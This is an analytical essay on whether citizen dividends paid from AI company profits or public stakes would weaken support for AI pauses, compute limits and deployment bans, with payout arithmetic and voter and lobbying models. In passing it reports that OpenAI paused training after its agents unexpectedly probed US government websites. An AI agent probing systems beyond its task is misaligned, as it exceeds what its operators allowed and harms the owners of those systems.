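# Whether citizen dividends from AI profits build constituencies against safety restrictions

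## Plans to pay citizens from AI profits and the worry about safety rules

A citizen dividend is a regular, equal cash payment to every citizen or resident from a shared source of income. The best-known example is in Alaska, where a state fund built on oil and mining revenue pays each resident around $1,000 a year, as the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman notes in the British magazine Prospect. In 2026 American politicians on the left and the right, along with some heads of AI companies, proposed something similar for artificial intelligence. The companies would hand over shares or pay a tax, and the public would get part of the proceeds. Critics fear that citizens who draw an income from AI companies, and a government that owns part of them, may be reluctant to slow those companies down when their products become dangerous.

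Most of the plans use a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns the state saves, spends or pays to citizens. How much a recipient would lose if AI profits fell depends on what the fund owns and on its payout rule, the formula that sets the yearly payment based on the fund's value or income.

Safety restrictions are rules that slow, cap or forbid AI development or use in order to reduce risk. Three kinds matter here. A pause is a temporary halt to training or developing the most capable models. A compute limit is a legal ceiling on the computing power used to train or run a model. A deployment ban forbids the release or use of a system. These would hurt a company's income in different ways, since it could keep selling its existing models during a pause but would lose the sales of a finished product under a deployment ban. The United States has already seen a milder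 restriction on deployment. Scenarica's newsletter analysis *The Shareholder's Brake* reports that in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to slow the release of its model GPT-5.6 because of its hacking ability, and that OpenAI limited it to about twenty vetted partners during a government review.

### The American plans

The largest plan comes from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. On 18 June 2026 he introduced a bill that his office described, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, as a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies. The companies would pay it in shares. According to the bill's summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. These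 companies would have to hand over half their equity 90 days after the law took effect, and companies that crossed the threshold later would owe the same. A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, so that the public owned half of the AI part only.

Each year the fund would send 5% of its market value to the Treasury. The senator's office estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so the first payout would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for everyone in the country if all of it went to cheques. But the bill also lets the Treasury spend the money on health care, education and housing, which would shrink the cheques.

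The payout rule uses market value, which matters because several of the companies make no profit. Munis (2026), reporting on the bill for Fortune in *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*, named OpenAI and Anthropic among them. If its shares paid no dividends, the fund would presumably have to sell some every year to pay out its 5%. Sanders told reporters that "we will see what happens", and that the public cannot lose money on shares it never bought. He is right that the public would have no purchase price to lose, but the cheque would still halve if the fund's value halved.

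An independent seven-member commission would run the fund and vote its shares. One seat would go to an expert in AI safety and another to an expert in managing large funds. The commissioners would have to promote both public safety and solvency.

Sanders wants restrictions on AI as well as payments to citizens. In his office's announcement, he says that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down", and in September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. If Congress passed both bills, Americans would receive a yearly cheque tied to the share prices of AI companies that were forbidden to build their most ambitious product. Sanders evidently expects voters to accept both. If the critics' worry is sound, the payments would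 make the restrictions harder to pass or to keep.

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in a policy paper that Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) dates to 6 April 2026. The fund would give every citizen a stake, including people with no money in financial markets, according to the central passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Brave New Coin reported that AI companies would supply part of the starting capital and that the returns would go directly to citizens. The fund would hold long-term assets in both AI companies and the wider economy, according to The Decoder. A restriction that cut the value of AI developers would therefore affect only part of the portfolio. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

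The offer that the Financial Times attributed to OpenAI in July is narrower. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), a new public wealth vehicle would hold 5% of OpenAI, at the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% too. Altman later said the reports contained "a lot of inaccuracies", but he didn't list them in the interview that Fortune (2026) covered.

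How such shares would turn into money for households is unsettled. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the White House was discussing voluntary transfers of shares, with dividends to all American households as one possible use. Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*, found two camps in the cabinet. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts that the federal government seeds for newborn children. Such an account gives its holder an equity stake (shares that gain or lose value with the company) but no yearly cheque. Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms for the US* (2026) lists other routes, including targeted taxes and federal funding in exchange for equity. Voters seem to like the general idea. In one July survey,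 69% backed transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*.

Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, proposed an "AI dividend" while he was running for Congress as a Democrat. It would work more like insurance, with payments beginning only "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to the policy memo covered in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*. The money would come from a tax on AI use, counted in tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), equity in the leading AI firms, and changes to tax rules that reward investment in AI when it leads to less work. Some of it would also pay for job training and independent oversight of AI, so a fall in AI use would reduce the token-tax revenue available for both the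 dividend and oversight.

### What Anthropic has proposed

Commentators often present Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as preferring to pay tax rather than give up shares, but its own documents are less definite. According to Scenarica, Anthropic refused to discuss equity and offered a "digital dividend" from taxes on the AI sector. In June 2026 Anthropic published an economic framework with three tiers, matched to unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and above any historical peak (Anthropic, 2026). The mildest tier includes investment accounts for every American, and Anthropic suggests equity in AI companies as one way to fund them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that the government's accounts can currently hold only index funds. For the most severe tier, Anthropic says it is not yet ready to advocate specific policies, but it lists candidates: higher capital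 gains tax; levies on tokens, computing power or revenue; a digital dividend; basic income; and AI sovereign wealth funds.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, leans further towards tax. In his personal essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could finance a universal basic income, though he also mentions universal capital accounts. The summary of the Sanders bill wrongly credits Anthropic with proposing national wealth funds that hold stakes in AI. The phrase comes from a list of outside ideas in Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), where the company warns that the ideas do not necessarily represent its positions. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* reports that an unnamed source denied Anthropic had held talks about a stake, while the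 company declined to comment.

Anthropic and Amodei pair these ideas with support for a form of deployment ban. Amodei wants mandatory outside testing for models above a threshold of computing power, and wants the government to be able to block those that present unacceptable risks. The threshold only determines which models need testing and does not limit computing power. Bores, Senator Sanders and Anthropic thus all favour some sharing of AI wealth and some restriction of AI, which shows that one political programme can include both. It is unclear whether the two could coexist for long once payments began.

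### Proposals abroad, and where things stand

In South Korea, the chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix approached trillion-dollar valuations in 2026, and the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, suggested on social media that the country consider a "citizen dividend" from the excess profits of AI. In *美国版“AI全民红利”？*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 鲍 treats his post as a forerunner of the American debate. In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in August. In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026) writes that the fund would take a share of the gains whenever public capital, infrastructure or data help create private value. Byrne openly wants AI to spread faster through the British economy, and he offers the fund partly as an answer to voters who ask what is in it for them. His dividend is meant to make people friendlier to AI, an effect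 that critics also expect but dislike.

By early December 2026, none of the American plans had become law, and no AI developer had announced a transfer of shares to a public fund. The Sanders bill had no cosponsors at its introduction, and Munis thought it unlikely to pass. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) still described the bill and OpenAI's offer as proposals on 5 November. There is also no fund to receive the shares. President Trump ordered one in February 2025, but sixteen months later it existed only on paper, according to Better Than Random's *Wind of change*. The government does own stakes in industrial companies, including 10% of the chip maker Intel, which it acquired in exchange for grants and holds without board seats or votes. Those stakes pay citizens nothing directly, but they show that Washington can become a shareholder quickly and without a new law.

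### The worry, and a reply to it

A few days after Senator Bernie Sanders announced his plan, Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) that public ownership "entangles corporate profit and valuation with the public interest". They say a government that owned half of the industry would have reason to clear away regulations, tolerate the exploitation of workers and users, and encourage AI adoption whether or not it was responsible. They expect the fund's managers to back chip sales as keenly as any private investor would. They would instead pursue two goals separately, raising money by taxing data centres' energy use or tokens, and putting competitive pressure on the companies through AI models built by public institutions.

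In Prospect, Zuckerman makes a similar case against the 5% offer. With hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares, he writes, the government would have "a strong disincentive to aggressively regulate them", and Altman may consider the stake cheap insurance. In Scenarica's paraphrase, Nat Purser, who advises on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, warns that a government could become less willing to enforce safety rules because enforcement would reduce the value of its investment. People with different political views share this worry. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects that a regulator might hesitate for this reason, and a writer at Tech Policy Press who is more open to public stakes wants a firm rule that they bring no protection from model-safety regulation.

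The newsletter Scenarica illustrates the conflict with a hypothetical public fund that owns 5% of OpenAI. A safety agency proposes a six-month hold on a new model, and the hold cuts the company's value by 10%. Scenarica estimates the public's paper loss at more than $2 billion, but that is too low, since a tenth of the $42.6 billion stake is about $4.3 billion. Someone at a meeting about the hold would have a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in the interest of the people whose money they manage) and could honestly object on that basis.

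Scenarica also claims that AI differs from oil because an owner and a regulator of oil both want the wells to produce. This seems wrong, since a government that owns oil and wants to limit climate change faces much the same conflict. Zuckerman uses Norway as a warning for that reason, as do Nathan Sanders and Schneier. Oil states are therefore a fair place to look for evidence.

Nearly all of these warnings concern governments, regulators and fund managers, with little about the people who would receive the cheques. The idea that recipients would become a constituency against safety restrictions, a group that votes, campaigns or lobbies for a shared interest, is a further claim that needs its own support.

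One reply is that a citizen dividend would add little, because the public and the state already have a financial interest in AI companies. According to Prospect, the seven largest American technology companies, all heavy investors in AI, make up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500 share index, up from just over a fifth in 2022. Anyone with a pension in an index fund has a stake in these companies, and so does a Treasury that taxes their profits and their shareholders' gains. Defenders of public stakes add that governments do restrict things that bring them money. They tax cigarettes and control them tightly, and Britain has collected revenue from fossil fuels while promoting electric cars.

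The reply has some force, since the White House did hold back GPT-5.6 when the stock market already depended on AI. But the White House owned no part of OpenAI at the time, so the episode doesn't show what an owner would have done. Adding to the existing dependence could also still do harm. Share ownership is very uneven, and an equal payment would reach millions of people who now have no direct financial reason to care how well an AI company does. The reply does establish the right comparison, which is between a country with a dividend and the same country without one, where AI companies are already large employers, taxpayers and holdings in pension funds.

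### The claim as a chain

Taken as a whole, the worry has four steps:

1. Regular payments give each citizen a personal stake in the profits or share prices of AI companies.
2. The stake changes people's opinions about pauses, compute limits and deployment bans.
3. Those opinions turn into organised pressure through votes, campaigns and lobbying.
4. Treasuries that rely on the money and managers who run the fund add pressure of their own.

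The argument about voters depends on all of the first three steps. If each step independently had a 70% chance of holding, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all three held. The argument about treasuries and fund managers does not depend on voters, so it could hold even in a country where no recipient thought about AI policy.

Assessing recipients' personal stake is mostly a matter of calculating how much a given restriction would reduce their payments, and how soon, under each payout rule. The loss would have to be large enough to matter compared with a household's income and with what the household would gain from safer AI. Recipients would also have to know that their payments depend on AI companies, which they may not realize if the money comes from the Treasury.

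The effect of ownership on opinions is harder to measure. A survey in which owners of AI shares oppose regulation more than other people do would prove very little, because people who like the industry are more likely to buy its shares. An experiment that gives shares to some people at random and later asks all participants about policy would provide much better evidence. The questions should be about actual restrictions, since someone can come to like the stock market more and still want to keep dangerous models from being released. Ownership could even increase support for safety rules, because an owner who expects payments for forty years has a reason to fear a catastrophe that would end them.

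Places that already pay residents a dividend, or share an industry's income with them, can provide evidence of organised pressure in their election results, campaign spending and lobbying records. Voters who punish a politician for cutting the cheque are protecting the payment, and they may not care about the industry that funds it. The worry about safety rules holds only if recipients also resist limits on the industry, or at least do so when its companies ask.

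The useful evidence about treasuries and fund managers is how they behave. For treasuries, this means whether governments regulate companies they own, or depend on for revenue, more gently than comparable companies elsewhere. The most helpful comparison would be of the same government before and after it acquired its financial interest, because governments that already favour an industry are probably quicker to invest in it. For fund managers, the evidence includes their votes at shareholder meetings and what they have told legislators when a proposed rule threatened the value of their holdings.

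## What a pause would cost each recipient

The critics' chain begins with the size of each person's stake. For a fund that pays out a fixed percentage of its value, one line of arithmetic gives the yearly payment:

yearly payment = fund value × payout rate ÷ population

Senator Bernie Sanders's office expects a $7 trillion fund and a 5% annual payout. Divided among about 342 million people, that is roughly $1,020 each per year, if the Treasury sends all of it out as cheques. The 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered would bring in far less. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, a 5% payout on that stake would be $2.13 billion a year, so a recipient who lost the whole payment would lose about $6 a year.

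How much each person would lose in a given year depends on the payout rule. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* bases payouts on current market value, so the next cheque would reflect the whole of any fall in the fund's value. Some funds instead pay a percentage of their average value over several years. The table shows what each person would lose per year if share values had been flat, then fell and stayed down.

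| Fund and fall in value | Immediate payout | Five-year average, first year | Five-year average, fifth year on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders fund, 10% | $102 | $20 | $102 |
| Sanders fund, 50% | $512 | $102 | $512 |
| 5% of OpenAI, 10% | $0.62 | $0.12 | $0.62 |
| 5% of OpenAI, 50% | $3.11 | $0.62 | $3.11 |

Averaging mostly changes the timing of losses. If the Sanders fund fell 10% for a single year and then recovered, each person would lose $102, either all at once without averaging or in five instalments of about $20 with it. If the fall lasted, averaging would save each person about $205 over the first five years.

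In a fast-growing fund, averaging can completely hide the loss at first. Suppose the fund had been growing by 20% a year when a pause halved its value. A payment based on the fund's five-year average would still rise slightly that year, because even the halved value exceeds the one that drops out of the average. If the fund then stayed flat, the payment would fall over the next four years to about 30% below its old level. Voters who react only to a smaller cheque would have no reason to complain until a year after the pause began, when it might already be over.

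A recipient who thinks like an investor would see a larger loss. Each person's share of the Sanders fund would be worth about $20,500, so they would lose about $2,050 in wealth from a lasting 10% fall and about $10,200 from a halving. These are the same losses as in the table, counted once instead of every year. But nobody could sell their share, so most people would probably judge the plan by the cheque.

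### How far a pause might move share prices

The falls of 10% and 50% are round numbers. One way to relate them to an actual pause is to treat the pause as a delay in income. Suppose investors discount future income at 10% a year, so that $1.10 next year is worth $1 today. If a one-year pause delayed all of an AI company's income by a year and did no other damage, the company would lose about 9% of its value, less whatever it earned in the meantime. A six-month pause would cost under 5%. The value would halve only if the delay lasted about seven years or the company permanently lost business, for instance to a foreign rival that kept going.

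A rough test came in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a deliberate global slowdown and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the idea. On the next trading day, 14 September, the chip maker Nvidia fell 3.4% and SoftBank, a Japanese company heavily invested in OpenAI, fell 10.7%, according to Choe (2026), in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*. The S&P 500 fell only 0.5%. Investors were reacting to the possibility of a slowdown, so an actual one might have cost them much more. If they thought it 20% likely, and if it explained Nvidia's entire fall, a certain slowdown would have cut Nvidia's value by 17%. But there was other bad news at the time. Oil prices were rising, the yield on ten-year government bonds briefly touched 5%, and Altman had said that OpenAI would probably delay selling shares to the public until the following year, which was bad news for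 SoftBank in particular.

The market's reaction to OpenAI's own pauses is harder to determine. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the August pause less than two hours before the market closed on the 18th. The Nasdaq index fell 1.3% that day and Nvidia fell 2.3%, which *Sinking AI stocks pull Wall Street further from its record* (Associated Press, 2026) attributed to high share prices and bond yields.

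News of the second pause came out over a weekend, after OpenAI agents behaved unexpectedly on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On Monday 28 September the Nasdaq fell 0.9%. Several chip makers fell, one by 8.7%, but Nvidia rose 1.7% after it enlarged its share buyback and a report suggested that China might let its companies buy Nvidia's newest chips. APA's *US-Börsen mit klaren Verlusten zum Wochenstart* (2026) lists the pause, oil prices and bond yields as causes of the day's losses. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields, oil prices jump* (2026) attributes them to oil prices and bond yields.

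Neither episode resembles a mandatory pause for the whole industry. OpenAI stopped voluntarily, its rivals carried on, and President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so they had no daily price.

The larger falls later that autumn help gauge what a pause might cost. On 5 November the Nasdaq dropped 5.5%, to 11.9% below its October record, and Nvidia lost 9.3% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Politics was part of the reason. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes investors' fears that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres, as well as worries about financing and returns. UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the new US data-centre capacity expected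 in 2028.

If the Sanders fund had existed and fallen as far as the Nasdaq did from its record, each person's yearly payment would have dropped by about $122, slightly more than the cost of a one-year pause in the delay calculation. The Nasdaq's fall happened within weeks, with no pause in force. *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (Choe, 2026) reported that AI shares fell sharply again on 4 December. Recipients would therefore have trouble telling the cost of a safety rule from ordinary market swings. This might make them slow to blame the rule, but it would also let a company blame the rule for a fall that had other causes.

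### Whether a pause could raise profits

Training new models is one of an AI developer's biggest expenses, and a developer could keep selling its existing models during a pause. Some people therefore suggest that a pause would make AI developers more profitable and might even increase the dividend.

The market's reaction on 14 September gives this idea some support. That morning the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Marvell fell 5% to 6%, while Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4% (Roytburg, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026). The split lasted until the close, when technology shares were down 1.67% and communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, were up 2.79% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings*, 2026). Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the big cloud companies would "stop building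 data centers" and collect the returns on those they already had. Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell, much as Amazon's cash flow surged after it cut back on building warehouses.

But a public fund would own companies that sell chips as well as those that buy them. The Sanders bill covers AI computing infrastructure, so Nvidia would presumably owe the fund half its shares. At Nvidia's record valuation of about $5.7 trillion, those shares would be worth $2.85 trillion, or around two-fifths of the $7 trillion that the senator's office had estimated for the whole fund some months earlier. A fund with so much in one chip maker would probably lose from a slowdown even if Alphabet and Microsoft gained.

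Higher profits also do not guarantee a higher share price, on which the Sanders payout depends. In the delay calculation, with income discounted at 10% a year, a company breaks even on a one-year pause only if it earns a tenth of its market value in cash during that year. That is about $85 billion for OpenAI, which does not yet make a profit. Saving on training would reduce its loss but is very unlikely to eliminate it. The result could differ for a dividend funded by a tax on profits, since profits might rise during the pause while share prices fell.

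The idea is more convincing if every company has to pause. Much of the spending on training may only keep each developer level with the others. If so, a pause for everyone would save them all money, and none would lose customers. If only some stop, the others catch up. The analyst Dan Ives made this point about OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that China was not slowing down. Luria doubted that the September slowdown was real, because no company had announced a moratorium on training. A pause would probably reduce a broad AI fund's value, though by less than a comparison with the chip makers would suggest.

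### A simple voter model

A small model shows how a stake of this kind could change a vote. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let r be the strictness of a restriction, from 0 for no rule to 1 for a complete halt. Person i values it at

B(r) − sᵢ × C(r)

Here B(r) is the safety benefit to that person, in money, and C(r) is the industry's total loss divided by the number of citizens. The term sᵢ is the person's share of the industry relative to the average share. Someone with no shares has an sᵢ of 0 and ignores the loss. If the public owns half the industry in equal parts, a citizen with no other shares has an sᵢ of 0.5 and counts half of C(r). If the public owns the whole industry this way, everyone has an sᵢ of 1 and counts all of C(r).

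Suppose, for example, that B(r) = 2r − r² and C(r) = r², so each extra bit of strictness brings less safety and costs more than the one before. A person's preferred strictness is then r = 1 ÷ (1 + s). The citizen without shares wants a complete halt (r = 1), the equal owner of a half-public industry wants r = 0.67, and the equal owner of a fully public one wants r = 0.5. Different curves would give different numbers, but a larger stake would still mean a preference for weaker rules.

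The Sanders plan would also take shares from people who already have them. If the fund's $7 trillion is half of the industry, the whole industry is worth about $41,000 per citizen, and a person with $410,000 in AI shares has an s of 10. After the transfer, that person keeps half of those shares and gets the same portion of the public half as every other citizen, for an s of 5.5. The strictness that person prefers rises from 0.09 to 0.15. In general, the transfer moves everyone's holdings closer to the average, so most voters become more reluctant to restrict AI and the largest shareholders become less reluctant. How far these changes offset each other depends on whether votes or lobbying have more influence.

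The stake is still small next to what people normally pay for safety. American regulators value a life saved at a little over $10 million in cost-benefit analyses. A recipient who valued their own life at $10 million would accept a $2,050 loss of wealth for any pause that cut their risk of death by more than about one in 4,900. For the 50% fall, the threshold is about one in 1,000. People who think AI could plausibly kill everyone would readily accept either loss. Those who consider the danger negligible would see no benefit in return, so a dividend would give them a new reason to vote against the pause.

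A recipient might even favour a pause on financial grounds. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster that ends the payments for good, and a recipient discounts future money at 4% a year. The stream of payments is then worth 20 times the yearly amount. A pause that permanently cut the payment by 10% but halved the yearly risk would leave that value unchanged. A recipient who expected the risk to fall by more than half would expect to gain financially from the pause.

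### When weighing the loss is good judgement

Voters with no AI shares might support a rule that destroys $800 of wealth per citizen for $300 worth of safety, because someone else bears the cost. If B covers every benefit of the rule and C every cost, and all of them fall within one country, a citizen with an equal share of a fully public industry makes the best choice for that country. On this view, a dividend corrects the bias of ignoring other people's losses, and a dividend from a half-public industry corrects half of it.

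But the owner's calculation leaves out people abroad and people not yet born. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they receive no cheque and have no vote. Suppose that safety benefits everyone alive equally, while the financial loss falls only on Americans. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so they get about 4% of the benefit. An American's self-interested vote would then match the interest of the whole world if their s were about 0.04. In the example above, that person wants r = 0.96. The citizen with no shares, who wants 1, is much closer to that than the Sanders recipient, who wants 0.67. Counting future generations would push the right s even closer to zero.

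The opposite argument is also possible, because foreigners and future people lose too when useful AI arrives late. Delaying a medicine harms patients everywhere, but C includes only shareholders' losses. If the wider losses exceed the safety gained, even a voter without shares may want too much restriction. Whether the dividend improves or distorts people's judgement therefore depends mainly on how large and how likely a global catastrophe is, and on how much a pause would reduce the danger.

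### Savings, wages and life without work

Many people without a dividend still have a stake, although the model assumes they have none. Someone with $100,000 of retirement savings in an S&P 500 fund has about a third of it in seven large technology companies. If those companies' stock fell 10%, that saver would lose about $3,300, more than the $2,050 loss on a share of the Sanders fund.

Wages can matter more than either. A pause would hurt people who build data centres or work for AI companies, but it would help workers whose jobs AI might take. Someone who earns $60,000 and has a 5% chance of losing their job to AI next year and spending six months out of work stands to lose an average of $1,500 in wages, compared with $102 from the dividend. As long as most people live on wages, their jobs will often give them a stronger reason than the dividend to support or oppose a pause.

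A pause would cost each recipient more if AI displaces most work and the dividend becomes a main source of income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy where income shifts from workers to the owners of machines. It holds the surplus that AI's owners collect constant at about an eighth of national output, which Wossnig considers conservative. Wossnig finds that if the surplus grew along with automation, it could double to a quarter of output, or approach half in an extreme case. American output is roughly $90,000 a person. If the public received half of the surplus in equal payments, each person would get about $5,600 a year in the conservative case and $22,500 in the extreme one.

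A person with no other income would feel a cut in that payment much more. Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of income hurts a rich person and a poor one equally. On that assumption, losing 10% of one's only income is about sixty times as painful as losing $102 on top of a $60,000 wage. The model could include this by multiplying each person's loss by how much an extra dollar matters to them. People who lived on the dividend would then weigh the loss heavily, even though their share was the same as everyone else's. Their government might not be able to protect them for long. In Wossnig's simulation, a state that promises a universal income without enough tax revenue builds up debt that grows out of control.

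The type of restriction would also matter more by then. A pause in training would leave existing systems earning money, so a dividend funded by current profits could continue, but one based on share prices might fall as investors expected less growth. A ban on systems already in use would cut profits directly, but it might also bring back some of the jobs lost to those systems. Recipients who still hoped to work might support it, while those too old or ill to work would lose income with no prospect of a job in return.

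## Who organises against a restriction

If the Sanders fund fell by 10%, Americans would lose about $102 each a year, or about $35 billion in total. Even a total loss that large might not lead people to organise. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each member of a group gains little from his or her own effort, and everyone benefits if a campaign succeeds, including those who did nothing. Each member therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. Economists call this a collective action problem.

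In a simple version of Olson's argument, a person acts only if

p × F × V > c

V is the group's total gain, F is the person's fraction of it, p is the chance that the person's effort decides the outcome, and c is what the effort costs. For a dividend recipient, F × V is $102. If a letter to Congress had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the loss, writing it would be worth a hundredth of a cent. An investor with $10 billion in AI shares would lose $1 billion from the same fall. If a $25 million campaign made a pause three percentage points less likely, it would be worth $30 million to that investor, who could pay for it alone and still expect to gain $5 million.

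Olson thought large groups organise mainly when they can force people to join, as some unions do, or when they offer members something outsiders cannot get. AARP, the American lobby for older people, offers its members discounts and access to insurance. Many join for these benefits and end up supporting its lobbying. An association of dividend recipients would probably need to offer similar benefits.

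The theory underestimates how often people act out of anger or duty. Millions vote although no single vote is likely to matter, and residents across the United States have campaigned against data centres. Voting also takes so little effort that a modest loss might change how someone votes, even if the same loss would never get anyone to attend a meeting.

### What politicians weigh

George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often want regulation, such as subsidies, fixed prices, or rules that keep rivals out, and get it by giving politicians votes and money. He tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where many farms used them and where railways mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

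On this view, AI companies would oppose restrictions on themselves and welcome those that hurt competitors. For example, Zuckerman suggests in Prospect that a public stake in OpenAI might encourage Washington to ban Chinese models on national security grounds. Such a ban would restrict deployment, and the fund's recipients would profit from it.

Sam Peltzman gave voters a larger part in "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation" (1976). His politician sets a price that pleases the industry when it is high and consumers when it is low. For AI, the politician would instead choose the strictness of a rule, r, to win as much support as possible. Call that support M, and let it depend on safety, S, and on the industry's profit, Π. Support is greatest where

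M_S × S′(r) = −M_Π × Π′(r)

Here S′(r) is the extra safety from a slightly stricter rule, and Π′(r), a negative number, is the change in profit. M_S and M_Π are the support, in votes and money, that the politician gains from one more unit of safety or profit. The politician tightens the rule until the support gained from greater safety equals the support lost through lower profits. Even a powerful industry rarely gets everything it wants, because the last concession would lose the politician more support than it gained.

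A dividend raises M_Π, because lower profits now also lose the politician votes among recipients, so the politician chooses a weaker rule. This may be the critics' best theoretical argument, because it doesn't require recipients to organise. The politician only has to expect them to notice a smaller cheque and vote accordingly.

### Who gains and who loses

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The table applies his distinction to the groups that a pause, a compute limit or a deployment ban would affect.

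| | Concentrated on a few | Spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of a restriction | AI companies and their large investors | Dividend recipients, and savers with index funds |
| Benefits of a restriction | Rivals that the rule does not cover, and firms that test models | People whom safer AI would protect, including those abroad and not yet born |

Without a dividend, most of the cost of a pause falls on a few companies and large shareholders, while the safety benefit goes to everyone. Wilson called this entrepreneurial politics. The companies can organise against a restriction much more easily than the public can organise for it, so a restriction usually needs a determined politician or campaigner to rouse the public, often after a disaster. Wilson's examples include the car safety laws of the 1960s, for which Ralph Nader campaigned.

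A dividend from public shares moves part of the cost of a restriction from the companies' investors to the public. If the public owned the whole industry, both the costs and the benefits would be widely spread, which Wilson called majoritarian politics. Few people would have much reason to organise on either side, and the outcome would depend mostly on general opinion. The Sanders plan would go halfway to full public ownership. OpenAI's reported 5% offer would leave 95% of the cost with investors.

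This is partly the opposite of what critics fear, since the transfer moves shares from people who organise easily to people who don't. But it might not reduce lobbying much. An investor whose possible loss fell from $1 billion to $500 million would still have good reason to pay for a $25 million campaign if it were likely enough to work.

### The price of influence

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman put this kind of bargaining into a formula in "Protection for Sale" (1994), a model of tariffs. Each organised industry offers the government campaign contributions that depend on the tariffs it sets. The government then weighs total contributions against the welfare of the whole population. It chooses the tariff on each industry's product so that

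tᵢ ÷ (1 + tᵢ) = [(Iᵢ − α) ÷ (a + α)] × (zᵢ ÷ eᵢ)

The symbols mean the following:

- tᵢ is the tariff on the product of industry i, as a fraction of its world price.
- Iᵢ is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it does not.
- α is the share of the population that belongs to any industry's lobby.
- a is the weight that the government gives to a dollar of general welfare, compared with a dollar of contributions.
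- zᵢ is the country's own output of the product divided by its imports.
- eᵢ is the percentage by which imports fall when the price rises by 1%.

Protection shrinks as lobbies represent more people because of the term Iᵢ − α. A tariff moves money from all consumers to the owners of one industry. A dollar for the owners of an organised industry counts as 1 + a to the government, because they would contribute up to a dollar to get it and their gain also counts towards the population's welfare. A dollar taken evenly from everyone counts as α + a, because a fraction α of the people who lose it have lobbies that would pay to keep it. The difference is 1 − α, which is Iᵢ − α for an organised industry. When lobbies represent everyone, they offer as much to stop the tariff as the industry offers to get it, so the tariff is zero.

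If a is 10 and zᵢ ÷ eᵢ is 2, an organised industry gets a tariff of 23% when lobbies represent 5% of the population. The tariff falls to 10.5% when they represent 50%, and to 1.9% when they represent 90%.

The reasoning can be adapted to AI safety. Suppose that looser rules add to AI profits but do harm that falls equally on everyone, and that a fraction α of the population owns the whole industry and lobbies for it. The government loosens the rules until

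extra harm ÷ extra profit = (1 + a) ÷ (α + a)

At a ratio of 1, the government would accept up to $1 of harm for another dollar of profit. If 5% of people own the industry and a is 1, the ratio is 1.90, so the government accepts up to $1.90 of harm. If the public then receives half the shares in equal parts, but the lobby still represents only the original 5%, the ratio falls to about 1.45. The rules become stricter, although no recipient has organised, because the lobby's members receive a smaller share of the profit. If everyone owned an equal share of the whole industry and the lobby represented all of them, the ratio would be 1.

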